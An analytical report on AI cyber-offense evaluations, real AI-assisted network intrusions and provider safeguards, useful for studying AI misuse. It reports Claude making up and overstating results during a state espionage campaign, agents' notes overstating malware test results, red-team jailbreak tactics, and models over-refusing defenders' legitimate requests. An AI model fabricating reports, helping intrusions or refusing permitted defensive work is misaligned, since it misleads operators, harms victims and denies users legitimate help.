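AISI divides the attack into steps that lead to a final goal and scores a model by how many it completes. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the model learns only whether it has finished the whole task, so even after completing 20 steps it gets no sign that it is on the right track.

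A long chain is much harder than its individual steps. If every step has the same chance of success and the steps are independent, then:

*chance of completing the chain = (chance of completing one step)^(number of steps)*

| Success rate on each step | Chance of completing 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |

Models that score 95 and 99 percent on separate tasks look almost equally good, but the better one would complete a 32-step attack nearly four times as often. Real attacks don't follow this calculation exactly, because some steps are harder than others and a model can often try again. A long attack also tests abilities that separate tasks leave out, such as remembering a password from hours earlier or abandoning a route that leads nowhere.

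AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this restricted Anthropic model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. But it completed the 32-step chain in only three of ten attempts.

When a test is a chain of steps, one difficult step can hide what a model could do later on. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range that ends in an attack on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. As AISI points out, this does not show that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems.

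### The Last Ones

The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the earlier models, averaged 16 steps. Seven others did worse, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts and was the first to complete all 32, which it did three times. Its seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps, not many more than Opus 4.6's average. Its most important advance was sometimes getting past whatever had stopped earlier models.

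With three successes in ten attempts, Mythos Preview's true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that a newer version completed the attack in six of ten attempts. Two equally capable versions could easily differ that much by chance, but the newer one also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier version never had.

A small improvement per step could also explain the increase. Under the simple formula above, a model needs to succeed at about 96 percent of steps to complete The Last Ones three times in ten, and at about 98 percent to complete it six times in ten. Progress on a long chain of steps may therefore look sudden even if the success rate per step rises gradually.

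### Longer attempts get further

AISI limited most models to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt, counting both what the model read and what it wrote. Mythos Preview was still improving with more tokens when it reached the limit, so AISI expects that it would have done better with a higher one. Some older models, including GPT-4o, were limited to 10 million tokens, which exaggerates the gap between them and the newest models.

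McFadyen and colleagues argue that researchers should report results over a range of token budgets, because a low score may only mean that the model ran out of tokens. Results at large budgets are more relevant to well-funded attackers, and those at small budgets to attackers with little money.

How an attacker divides the budget may also matter. In the same study, splitting a fixed budget among several shorter attempts helped least on tasks where the model's actions had lasting effects on its working environment. McFadyen and colleagues left the hacking tests out of that comparison, but a network attack is a task of this kind, and ten attempts that all stop at step 16 are of little use to an attacker who wants to control the network.

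In April, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable and weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody had given it access. The ranges had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that many companies use, and models faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alerts. AISI therefore could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended organisation.

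### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI built it with SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The range followed many standard defensive practices, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way to take it over.

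AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December. All three models came from OpenAI.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to solve | Not applicable | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost to solve | Not applicable | $429 | $168 |

AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for these runs, so the results show what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get from them. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI later released with restrictions on help with hacking.

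An infrastructure fault unrelated to the attack cut short a twelfth run with GPT-6 Astra. Even with so few runs, the results are good evidence of reliability on this network, since 12 successes in 12 attempts would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 78 percent.

The failure of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, is less certain evidence that it lacks the ability. AISI acknowledges that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Still, GPT-6 Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in Booz Allen's tests.

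Many headlines used the fastest of 12 attempts, in which GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also objects to press accounts in which the model did in five hours what had taken people five months. People spent those five months building the network, so the comparison doesn't show how long skilled people would need to break into it.

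The cost figures cover model usage but not the people who set up the runs. Even so, $168 is very little for an attack on a whole company network. It would pay for less than three hours of a professional tester's work at the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues give.

### What a planted route does to a result

Designers who plant an attack route in a network know that a solution exists, and they can divide it into steps to measure partial progress. But they tend to choose weaknesses they already understand, which models may recognise from training data or public exercises. A planted route also guarantees that a good enough model will eventually succeed if it persists, which is not true of every real network.

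Without a planted route, a model has to find mistakes that the builders did not know they had made, which is closer to a real intruder's position. Failure is also harder to interpret, because the model may lack skill or the network may have no usable weakness. The Astra models succeeded on Zero Energy, so GPT-5.6 Sol failed on a network that does have a usable weakness.

The Astra models applied known techniques, but they also formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI calls this "original and experimental security research" and had not seen it in its ranges before. If the models can do the same elsewhere, an organisation can't assume that fixing the weaknesses on a published list makes it safe.

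The institute also thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical", the top level of OpenAI's cyber risk scale. One criterion for that level is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

AISI misconfigured the range, which gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended. The models had no login credentials, but AISI considers their position equivalent to an assumed breach. Zero Energy therefore did not properly test whether the models could break in from outside.

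The mistake makes it less accurate to call Zero Energy a hardened network, but it probably does not explain the whole result, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start and still failed. Real companies also misconfigure their systems, so a real attacker could benefit from a similar error. But AISI wanted to measure performance against a particular set of defences, and one of them was not working as planned. In the next version, AISI will test attacks from outside and attacks from an existing foothold separately.

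AISI calls Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot say precisely how much harder. The two results come from different networks and different developers' models, and AISI has not yet published results for Anthropic's models on Zero Energy. The comparison therefore does not show whether the Astra models are better attackers than Mythos Preview.

### What active defenders would change

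Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team watched for the models or responded to them. The runs therefore do not show how often defenders would have caught the models or how long the models could have kept their access.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model always takes over an unwatched network but triggers 100 alerts in the process. If each alert has a 2 percent chance of getting it expelled by a security team, the model will succeed about 13 percent of the time against that team. If it triggers only 20 alerts, it will succeed about 67 percent of the time. Two models with perfect scores on an unwatched range could therefore pose very different risks to a company with a good security team.

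At the median speeds, defenders would have had about 15 hours to stop GPT-6.2 Astra and nearly two days to stop GPT-6 Astra. A team that investigates alerts within an hour would have many chances to stop either model, but a company whose only security specialist works office hours might not notice the faster one until the next morning.

Defenders can also change the network during the attack, for example by disabling an account or disconnecting a machine. The attacker then has to make a new plan, perhaps without access that took hours to gain. Neither of AISI's company ranges tested whether models can replan in this way.

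Counting the alerts from an undefended run would not show how well a model would do against defenders. AISI did not penalise noisy actions in The Last Ones, so models had no reason to avoid triggering alerts. A model that knew it had to avoid detection might work more slowly and carefully, but it might also fail more often as a result. The effect on its success rate is therefore hard to predict.

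A low success rate would not necessarily deter criminals. If an attempt costs $168 and 13 percent of attempts succeed, an attacker would spend roughly $1,300 on model usage per successful intrusion. Defenders who expel the agent protect their own organisation, but the attacker can then try another. This calculation assumes that criminals can obtain such a model without its safeguards, and AISI's test did not examine whether they can.

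### Smaller than a real company, and cut off from the internet

Like the Vienna practice network, the range was smaller than most company networks. It also had no real users or cloud systems, whereas a real attacker could deceive an employee or exploit a cloud account.

The models had no internet access during the runs. A real attacker could look up documentation, download tools or consult another model, so in this respect the test probably understated what the models can do.

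AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and believes the models can probably do more. This is reasonable as a description of capability, since a different harness, a larger budget or better instructions could only add to what the models have already shown. But their success rate could be much lower on a real network defended by a competent security team.

It is unclear how much the results reveal about Active Directory in particular. AISI's April evaluation does not mention the directory, and neither does Thesis9's account of Zero Energy. The directory probably plays a part in these ranges, because taking over a company network usually involves taking over its directory, and SpecterOps is well known for software that maps routes to control through Active Directory. But the published scores do not separate skill with directory accounts and permissions from other skills, such as finding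 flaws in software. The Vienna and Booz Allen tests are more direct evidence about skill with Active Directory.

### Advice to defenders

In April, AISI recommended basic measures: regular security updates, strong access controls, careful configuration and thorough logging. Access controls and configuration are the most relevant of these to Active Directory.

The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results on the day AISI published them. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warns that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC advises IT teams to reassess their risk, expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours.

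That advice mainly concerns initial entry, which the Zero Energy runs largely skipped because of the misconfiguration. It is still sensible, because an agent that moves through a network well makes each successful entry more dangerous. But the runs provide more evidence about what happens after entry, and they suggest that organisations should also limit what an intruder can reach from one machine and have somebody ready to act on alerts.

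A week earlier, the NCSC had said that AI was not making established security practices obsolete. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports its argument that AI leaves less room for error to organisations that neglect the basics. The Zero Energy result is some evidence against the NCSC's view, because the range's designers had followed many of those practices and the Astra models still got through every time. It does not refute that view, because the range contained a serious configuration error and had no security team. A test with the error corrected and active defenders would show much more clearly how far good practice still protects a company against these models.

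## What real intrusions show about attackers' use of assistants

Real intrusions involve the users and defenders that AISI's test networks lacked. Most public accounts of them come from AI providers and security companies. Providers can read attackers' exchanges with their models but often have to infer what happened to the victim, while security companies can examine the victim's network but rarely see those exchanges. Neither can observe how the same attack would have gone without AI.

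### What 832 banned accounts used Claude for

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had identified the accounts. The researchers left out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to match the user's activity to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. They recorded 13,873 actions, which covered all 14 attacker aims listed in the edition they used.

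| What the model helped with | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Building malware and other attack capabilities | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 56% |
| Disabling or weakening security software | 55% |
| Gaining privileges or causing damage | 22.5% |
| Moving between machines | 6.5% |

Most of these users wanted help with preparation. Moving between machines made up only 0.7 percent of the recorded actions. In the second half of the year, activity shifted slightly from building tools toward working inside networks.

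Guru and colleagues also found fewer attacks on Active Directory than they expected from its importance in real intrusions, though they give no figure. Attackers may not need to ask Claude about Active Directory, because existing tools already automate much of the attack. They may ask a different model, or Claude may refuse. Some of the 832 users may never have got into a network, and a ban may have stopped others before they reached Active Directory. The data end two months before Happe and Cito reported that models could take over all three domains of their practice network.

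### A score for concern, not for success

The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100:

*risk score = threat (0–35) + the model's contribution (0–35) + impact (0–30)*

The threat points reflect the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection. Claude itself grades the skill. The second part scores how far the model could enable the harm, with more points for products that can act on their own. The impact points reflect actual or potential consequences.

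Many risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero in one makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead so they would notice a user who had built working malware, even if there was no known victim. The score therefore doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. It also doesn't measure uplift, because a skilled criminal who could have done the same work without Claude can still score highly.

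The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5 percent in the first half of the year to 56.1 percent in the second. The researchers believe attackers are using AI for riskier work, but they accept better detection may explain some of the increase.

Users who asked for help moving between machines had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of this gap exists because the scoring gives that activity a high weight, so it is weaker evidence than it looks.

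About 80 percent of the users had misused Claude Code, so the data are mostly about an agent. Users who had only used the chat interface had risk scores statistically indistinguishable from the others', but at most about 166 accounts had avoided Claude Code, which is too few to rule out a real difference.

### The case for orchestration

The number of techniques a user asked about correlated only weakly with their risk score (0.27) and accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in scores. The median user employed 16 techniques. The only user the researchers identify as having the maximum score of 100 employed 30, and several low-risk users employed more.

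Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration set this user apart. The user, a state-sponsored group, had built a harness in which Claude linked the stages of an attack and chose many of the next steps itself. The conclusion is plausible, but it depends heavily on this one group, which would also have scored highly for its intent and for breaking into government systems. The researchers could not count orchestration across the 832 accounts because ATT&CK has no category for it.

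### What people still did in the November 2025 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes that group's attacks in detail. Anthropic detected the attacks in mid-September 2025 and attributed them to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

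Claude Code did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It searched for weaknesses, wrote and tested attack code, tried stolen credentials, and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and decided when to move from looking around to attacking, whether to use stolen credentials, and what data to take. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

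Anthropic based its estimate on the volume and pace of requests, which reached several per second, far too fast for somebody typing into a chat window. This is good evidence that an agent did the work. But the percentages only measure the amount of activity, and a two-minute decision to attack a particular ministry may matter more than hours of scanning. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the human share includes time spent building the harness.

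Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made up results. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

A well-resourced state group could probably have carried out the same intrusions with more staff, since the campaign relied mainly on freely available tools. The campaign is therefore better evidence that assistants increase attackers' throughput than that they give attackers new capabilities. It also provides little evidence about Active Directory. The intrusion that Guru and colleagues describe went through a victim's cloud systems, and neither account mentions an attack on a Windows domain.

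Experts have disagreed about how typical the campaign was. In July 2026, Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) called it an anomaly rather than a sign of a trend. Two months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated. One politically motivated individual, for example, targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14. But Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable or new, so they show that other attackers can work this way, but not how many do.

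People also directed every step in several of the most serious compromises in Anthropic's later report, so serious harm does not require a highly autonomous assistant.

### AI-written tools for mapping a directory

Two investigations in mid-2026 found attackers using AI to help write software that maps Active Directory networks. The first began in May, when a device registered under a customer's account set off alerts at the security company Sophos. The attacker was using the programming tool Cursor and several AI agents, one running on Claude Opus 4.5, according to Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* (2026). The project included a control panel for exploring Active Directory and a lab for testing malware against security products.

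The control panel collected results, chose the next action from a fixed list and sent the work to other machines. It resembled an AI agent, but no language model made its decisions. AI had helped write the project's software, while people reviewed the malware tests and directed the changes.

The evidence of AI use is unusually strong because Sophos could examine the attacker's device, which contained the agents' instructions and a history of the code. The evidence that the malware worked is weaker. According to the agents' notes, nearly all of it could get past the security products, but Sophos found that the recorded test results did not necessarily support this.

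Sophos estimates that the agents cut weeks of work to days, but it had no similar project without AI for comparison. The agents took techniques from published research, and software for mapping Active Directory already existed, so a competent developer could probably have built the panel without AI or used an existing tool. The operator who used the agents later deployed ransomware and stole data.

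The second investigation, described in Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* (2026), concerned an intrusion on 3 June. The attacker used stolen credentials to log in to a Windows server and, within minutes, ran a script that looked for the domain controller. The script then listed the domain's users, computers and groups and put the results in a neatly formatted report.

Huntress, also a security company, had no record of a conversation with a model and inferred from the script itself that AI had written it. The script's title described it as "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED", as if somebody had repeatedly pasted error messages into a chat. The script had five different ways of finding the domain controller and still contained an example server name that the attacker had not replaced. Huntress calls it "undeniably" AI-generated, which is a little too strong because people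 also leave placeholders in code, but the signs are convincing together. They don't show whether this attacker prompted the model or got the script from somebody else.

The script probably gave the attacker little new capability. Ordinary accounts can read much of a directory by default, and the attacker later used a well-known tool to look for shared folders. A newly written script may avoid security software that recognises only known files, but this one was noisy, and Huntress reconstructed it from Windows logs. Huntress says that AI did not make a major difference in this incident. Its broader conclusion that such scripts lower the barrier to cybercrime may be correct, but this case is weak evidence for it because the attacker already had working credentials.

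### A low-skilled attacker who took over real domains

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, investigated a case more relevant to uplift. Its report, *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group who got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker then used credentials from the firewalls to enter internal networks. In several organisations, they compromised Active Directory and copied complete credential databases.

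AWS rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium. It could see how the attacker worked because they had left AI-generated attack plans, victims' details and source code on a publicly accessible server. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services, one mainly to plan and to code tools, and another for extra advice when they got stuck inside a network. In one case, they gave a model the full layout of a victim's network, with working credentials, and asked how to reach more systems.

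This is close to what a chat assistant does, and the advice could be specific to the target. But when the network did not match the plan, the attacker could not fix failed attacks or find a different approach. They usually moved on from well-defended targets, and in their notes on one victim they acknowledged that its main systems were well protected.

AWS believes that an operation of this size would previously have required a larger and more skilled team. That seems reasonable about the number of targets and the amount of custom software, but it is less clear that the attacker needed AI to take over the domains. The attacker got into the firewalls through weak passwords, then used well-known tools. At least one domain administrator's password was either weak or already exposed in the firewall's files. Someone with the same skills might have taken over a few of these domains without AI,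 but they probably could not have attacked so many organisations in five weeks.

### Turning to AI during an attack

The security company Symantec investigated an intrusion that allows a rough before-and-after comparison, described in *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* (2026). On 22 September 2026, the attackers typed short commands by hand, made spelling mistakes and tried the same blocked program five times in about 20 minutes. The next day, they ran around 50 long scripts without a typing error. About ten minutes after they first examined the retailer's network-monitoring software, they had used part of it to run commands on another server.

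Some of the scripts contained comments that read like a model's reasoning. The attackers waited at least seven seconds between scripts and paused for several minutes before changing their approach. Symantec therefore has high confidence that they used AI, and moderate confidence that a person was copying text between the victim's server and an AI tool. If so, this is one of the few public cases in which something like a chat assistant helped with an attack in progress.

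The comparison has the same weakness as Meta's trial, since the AI-assisted phase came second. The attackers had a night to think, and a more skilled colleague may have taken over. Similar scripts had also appeared elsewhere in the network on 18 September, so the hand-typed phase did not really predate the use of AI. Symantec linked the attackers' files and servers to two earlier intrusions that showed no signs of AI, which suggests they could break into organisations without it. AI seems to have given them a quick way around one obstacle. They later stole domain credentials, but Symantec saw no data theft or encryption.

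In another case from September, AI may have helped with Active Directory itself. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu, 2026) describes a ransomware attacker who broke into a group of British schools and connected their separate domains, so that accounts from one could log in to another. The attacker took minutes to start a new task, but when a command failed, they tried again within 40 to 101 seconds, whether they had changed it slightly or rewritten it completely.

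Baciu, of the security company Bitdefender, takes this to mean that a person chose the tasks and a model handled the retries. Models may be well suited to connecting domains, because the work is fiddly and each error message helps with the next attempt. But he could not examine the attacker's machine, so he doesn't know which model was used or whether somebody copied the commands by hand. An experienced administrator could also have connected the domains without AI.

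### Selection in what investigators see

These cases are not a random sample of attacks, or even of attacks that involve AI. A provider sees only its own users, as Anthropic acknowledges. The firewall attacker used at least two AI services, so no single provider could have seen everything the attacker asked.

American providers may see no part of an attack that uses a Chinese model. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) reports an FBI alert about ARTEX, an agent framework that was designed for authorised security tests but has been adopted by attackers. Chinese models were the most common in the copies that attackers controlled, partly because they were cheap and had no apparent safeguards against this use. The sample is selective because it covers only one framework.

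Security companies mostly see attacks that somebody has detected. Suppose 100 skilled attackers and 900 beginners use AI. If investigators identify 5 percent of the skilled attackers and 40 percent of the beginners, they will know of 5 skilled attackers and 360 beginners. Skilled attackers would make up about 1 percent of the known cases, although they are 10 percent of the total.

Attackers' carelessness also makes AI use easier to prove. Sophos had the attacker's device, AWS found an unprotected server, and Huntress found a placeholder that nobody had replaced. A more careful attacker might have left none of this evidence behind. Sophos concludes that AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can prove.

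Companies also prefer to write about striking cases. An attacker who gets bad advice from a chatbot and gives up is unlikely to appear in a report, so the published cases probably make AI look more useful than it is on average. The trend is uncertain too. Symantec has investigated dozens of AI-assisted attacks since May 2026, most in September, but investigators have also been learning what to look for.

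These filters probably hide chat assistants more than agents. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, tracked campaigns in which autonomous agents used standard tools but left distinctive traces. But a person who reads a chatbot's advice and types a short command leaves much the same traces as someone who learned the command from a manual. Unless the provider notices the conversation or investigators recover the attacker's files, the chatbot's help may never appear in the data.

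## What the safeguards on deployed assistants change

A provider that can read attackers' conversations can also refuse to help them. Some of the laboratory tests, such as AISI's Zero Energy runs, removed that possibility, so they measured what a model can do when nothing restricts it. Customers usually get less help than that, and for some requests almost none.

### How far help can fall below capability

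OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) directly measures the difference safeguards make. The company compiled a set of advanced hacking requests, including some about gaining privileges, and counted how often each model responded. Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for security professionals, with a Blue tier for general defensive work and a Red tier for specialists.

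| Model and type of access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary customers | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber by training GPT-5.6 Sol further, partly so that it would refuse less. The extra training improved some skills, but the ordinary model did better on one hard test of exploit-writing under the standard limits. Most of the gap between 1.5 and 95 percent therefore seems to come from different refusal rates rather than different skill. The figures count responses whether or not the advice was correct. They cover only requests that the public model is supposed to refuse, so they don't show how often it refuses security questions in general.

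For a single request, the relationship is roughly:

*chance of useful help = chance that the model answers × chance that the answer works*

Suppose a strong model answers 2 percent of harmful requests and 90 percent of its answers work, while a weaker model answers half of them and 40 percent of its answers work. The strong model gives useful help with about 2 percent of the requests and the weaker one with 20 percent, so an attacker would be better off with the weaker model.

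Providers train the model itself to refuse certain requests. This training leaves the model's knowledge largely intact, so testing it without refusals can reveal skills that customers rarely see.

Filters are separate software that screens requests and can block ones that the model would have answered. Removing them, as Daybreak Blue does, raised the completion rate in OpenAI's test by only half a percentage point, so the model's own refusals would evidently have stopped almost all of these requests. The filters might have done the same, and they still offer protection when the model answers a request it should refuse.

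Account monitoring can reveal a pattern over time that no single request shows. The provider can then ban the user, but the user may already have received a lot of help. All 832 accounts in Anthropic's study had used Claude for malicious work before the company banned them.

Unlike the other safeguards, verified access lets the assistant give more help to people whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. It also makes strict limits on everyone else easier to justify.

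Ordinary users run into these limits, as half of the participants with AI did in RAND's trial, but the limits vary a lot between models.

### Scale AI's 1,849 misuse prompts

Scale AI, a company that tests models for their developers, compared six models in September 2026. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports the results without naming the models. People wrote 1,849 prompts covering eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Each was a single message with no follow-up. An answer counted as a violation if a language model judged it to be oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on.

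The leading open-weight model committed a violation on 44 percent of the approximately 1,850 prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16 percent, and the best two stayed under 1 percent.

The 44 percent figure has a margin of error of only about two points because the test used so many prompts. The larger uncertainty is how well those prompts represent what attackers ask. The test also didn't establish whether the answers worked. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so the results for the best two are hard to interpret without knowing how often they refuse legitimate requests.

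In its wider testing work, Scale scores the request and the response separately. Graders first judge the request from the prompt alone, because a harmless response can make a malicious prompt look innocent and a dangerous one can make an innocent prompt look malicious. They then judge how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to do. Working code brings the user closer than an explanation does, because the user only has to find a target and doesn't have to write the code as well.

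The two scores together determine how serious a failure is. When a model supplies a working scanning program, Scale counts a medium failure if the user wanted to check their own code and a critical one if the user had named a target. Graders also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. The 44 percent figure comes from the simpler judgement of the answers, not from this two-part method.

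Scale calls the second score "capability uplift", but it is an opinion about one answer, not a measurement of uplift.

Scale sells this kind of testing to AI developers, businesses and governments, so it benefits if they worry about misuse. The gap between the open-weight model and the best closed ones is too large to dismiss for that reason, but outsiders can't check it without the prompts or the models' names. Because the closed models also differ from one another, an attacker can choose the most permissive commercial product, and the safeguards on the strictest ones then make no difference.

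### What refusals cost defenders

Defenders often have to ask the same questions as attackers. Oathout and colleagues believe that developers, students and defenders make up the overwhelming majority of people who ask for help with them. If so, even an accurate safeguard can block more legitimate requests than attackers' requests. For example, if 20 of every 1,000 security requests came from attackers, a model that refused 95 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest would turn away 19 attackers' requests and 49 legitimate ones.

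*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), by another group at Scale, measured how often models refused requests from people known to be defenders. It analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2 percent of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6 percent.

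| Type of request | Refused |
|---|---|
| Tightening a system's settings ("hardening") | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

The rate for hardening is the most worrying for Active Directory, given its permissive settings.

The models refused 30.5 percent of the requests that contained attack-related words such as "exploit", compared with 11.2 percent of the students' other requests, a ratio of 2.72. The paper calls the two groups equivalent in meaning, but the researchers sorted them by keyword and did not match them by task, so students may have used these words mostly when asking about more sensitive work.

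The ratio also overstates how much the words mattered. The published rates imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained them, and that those requests accounted for about one in eight refusals. A statistical model based only on whether a request contained attack words or a claim of authority could barely predict refusals. A model that used a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning did much better. The chatbots seem to have reacted more to a request's general resemblance to harmful ones than to particular words.

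The students told a model that they were authorised, but this didn't help. That is understandable, because an attacker can make the same claim and the model can't check it.

The true refusal rates are probably lower than the published ones, which come from an automatic count. In a check of 200 answers, the software found refusals in 50 percent, while human readers found them in 35 percent. The tested models also date from 2024, but Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August 2026 that many defenders were still meeting high refusal rates across frontier models.

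Campbell (2026) argues in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* that this burden falls on defenders while attackers face no equivalent constraint. That is true of attackers who use unrestricted models, but those who use commercial assistants also get refusals. It is also unclear how much the refusals hurt the students, because the paper describes a comparison between teams' refusal rates and their competition scores but doesn't report the result.

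### Access for verified professionals

Verified access requires users to prove their authority outside the chat. To join Daybreak, people and organisations must pass identity checks, sign legal statements about their work and accept monitoring and limits on use. Since September 2026, OpenAI has also required individual members to log in with a physical security key. This is sensible because a stolen Red account would help a criminal far more than an ordinary account would.

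The most relevant example for Active Directory is SpecterOps, a specialist firm that helped AISI build its test networks. It joined OpenAI's access programme in April 2026. On 5 November, SpecterOps (2026) announced that it would bring the capabilities of the Red tier's restricted models to business customers for authorised security tests and vulnerability research.

SpecterOps's mapping software, BloodHound, may find billions of routes by which an attacker could take control of a large organisation's network. In June, SpecterOps (2026) explained that the hard part is deciding which to close first. The company wants models to rank the routes as a real attacker would, considering which credentials are within reach and which machines are monitored. The same ranking would help an attacker, which is a good reason to control who can request it.

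A competitor, TrustedSec, announced similar plans in October. It intends to use the models only with a client's permission, within limits agreed for each job, and with its consultants checking the findings. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces a newer restricted model that is itself trained to stay within the scope researchers set.

Both security firms have mainly described their plans, so there is little evidence yet of how much verified access helps defenders. Verified access is also likely to favour established companies. A school's only IT administrator may need the help just as much but have less time to apply for it.

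### Removing some of the skill itself

Most of these safeguards depend on the provider running the model. A developer that releases an open-weight model can't monitor or ban the people who download it, and they can often undo its refusal training. Moonshot, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, therefore tried to limit what its Kimi K3.1 Pro was capable of doing.

Moonshot removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and trial-and-error exercises but kept general programming skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent (*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33 percent.

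The model's failure rate on that test doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the cut removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. An attacker who switched from Kimi K3 to the new model would still gain a lot. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that would push cyber capability beyond what already existed.

The cut may matter even less for Active Directory. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes it as a reduction in the ability to write working exploits, which an intruder may not need to take over a directory. Tests of Kimi K3 suggest that writing exploits and taking over networks are partly separate skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of exploit in any of 41 tasks. Yet it completed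 The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, in one of ten attempts.

### Open-weight models some months behind

Commercial assistants might be a small part of the risk if they refuse nearly all serious requests, and OpenAI's 1.5 percent figure and the scores of Scale's best two models support that view. The usual objection is that attackers can wait for an open-weight model to catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

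The lag was about four months on short tasks and nearly seven on The Last Ones. AISI has more confidence in the shorter figure because it tested far more short tasks than networks. Kimi K3, which came out in July, averaged 17 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, while the best American models averaged 28.5 with their system safeguards off. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

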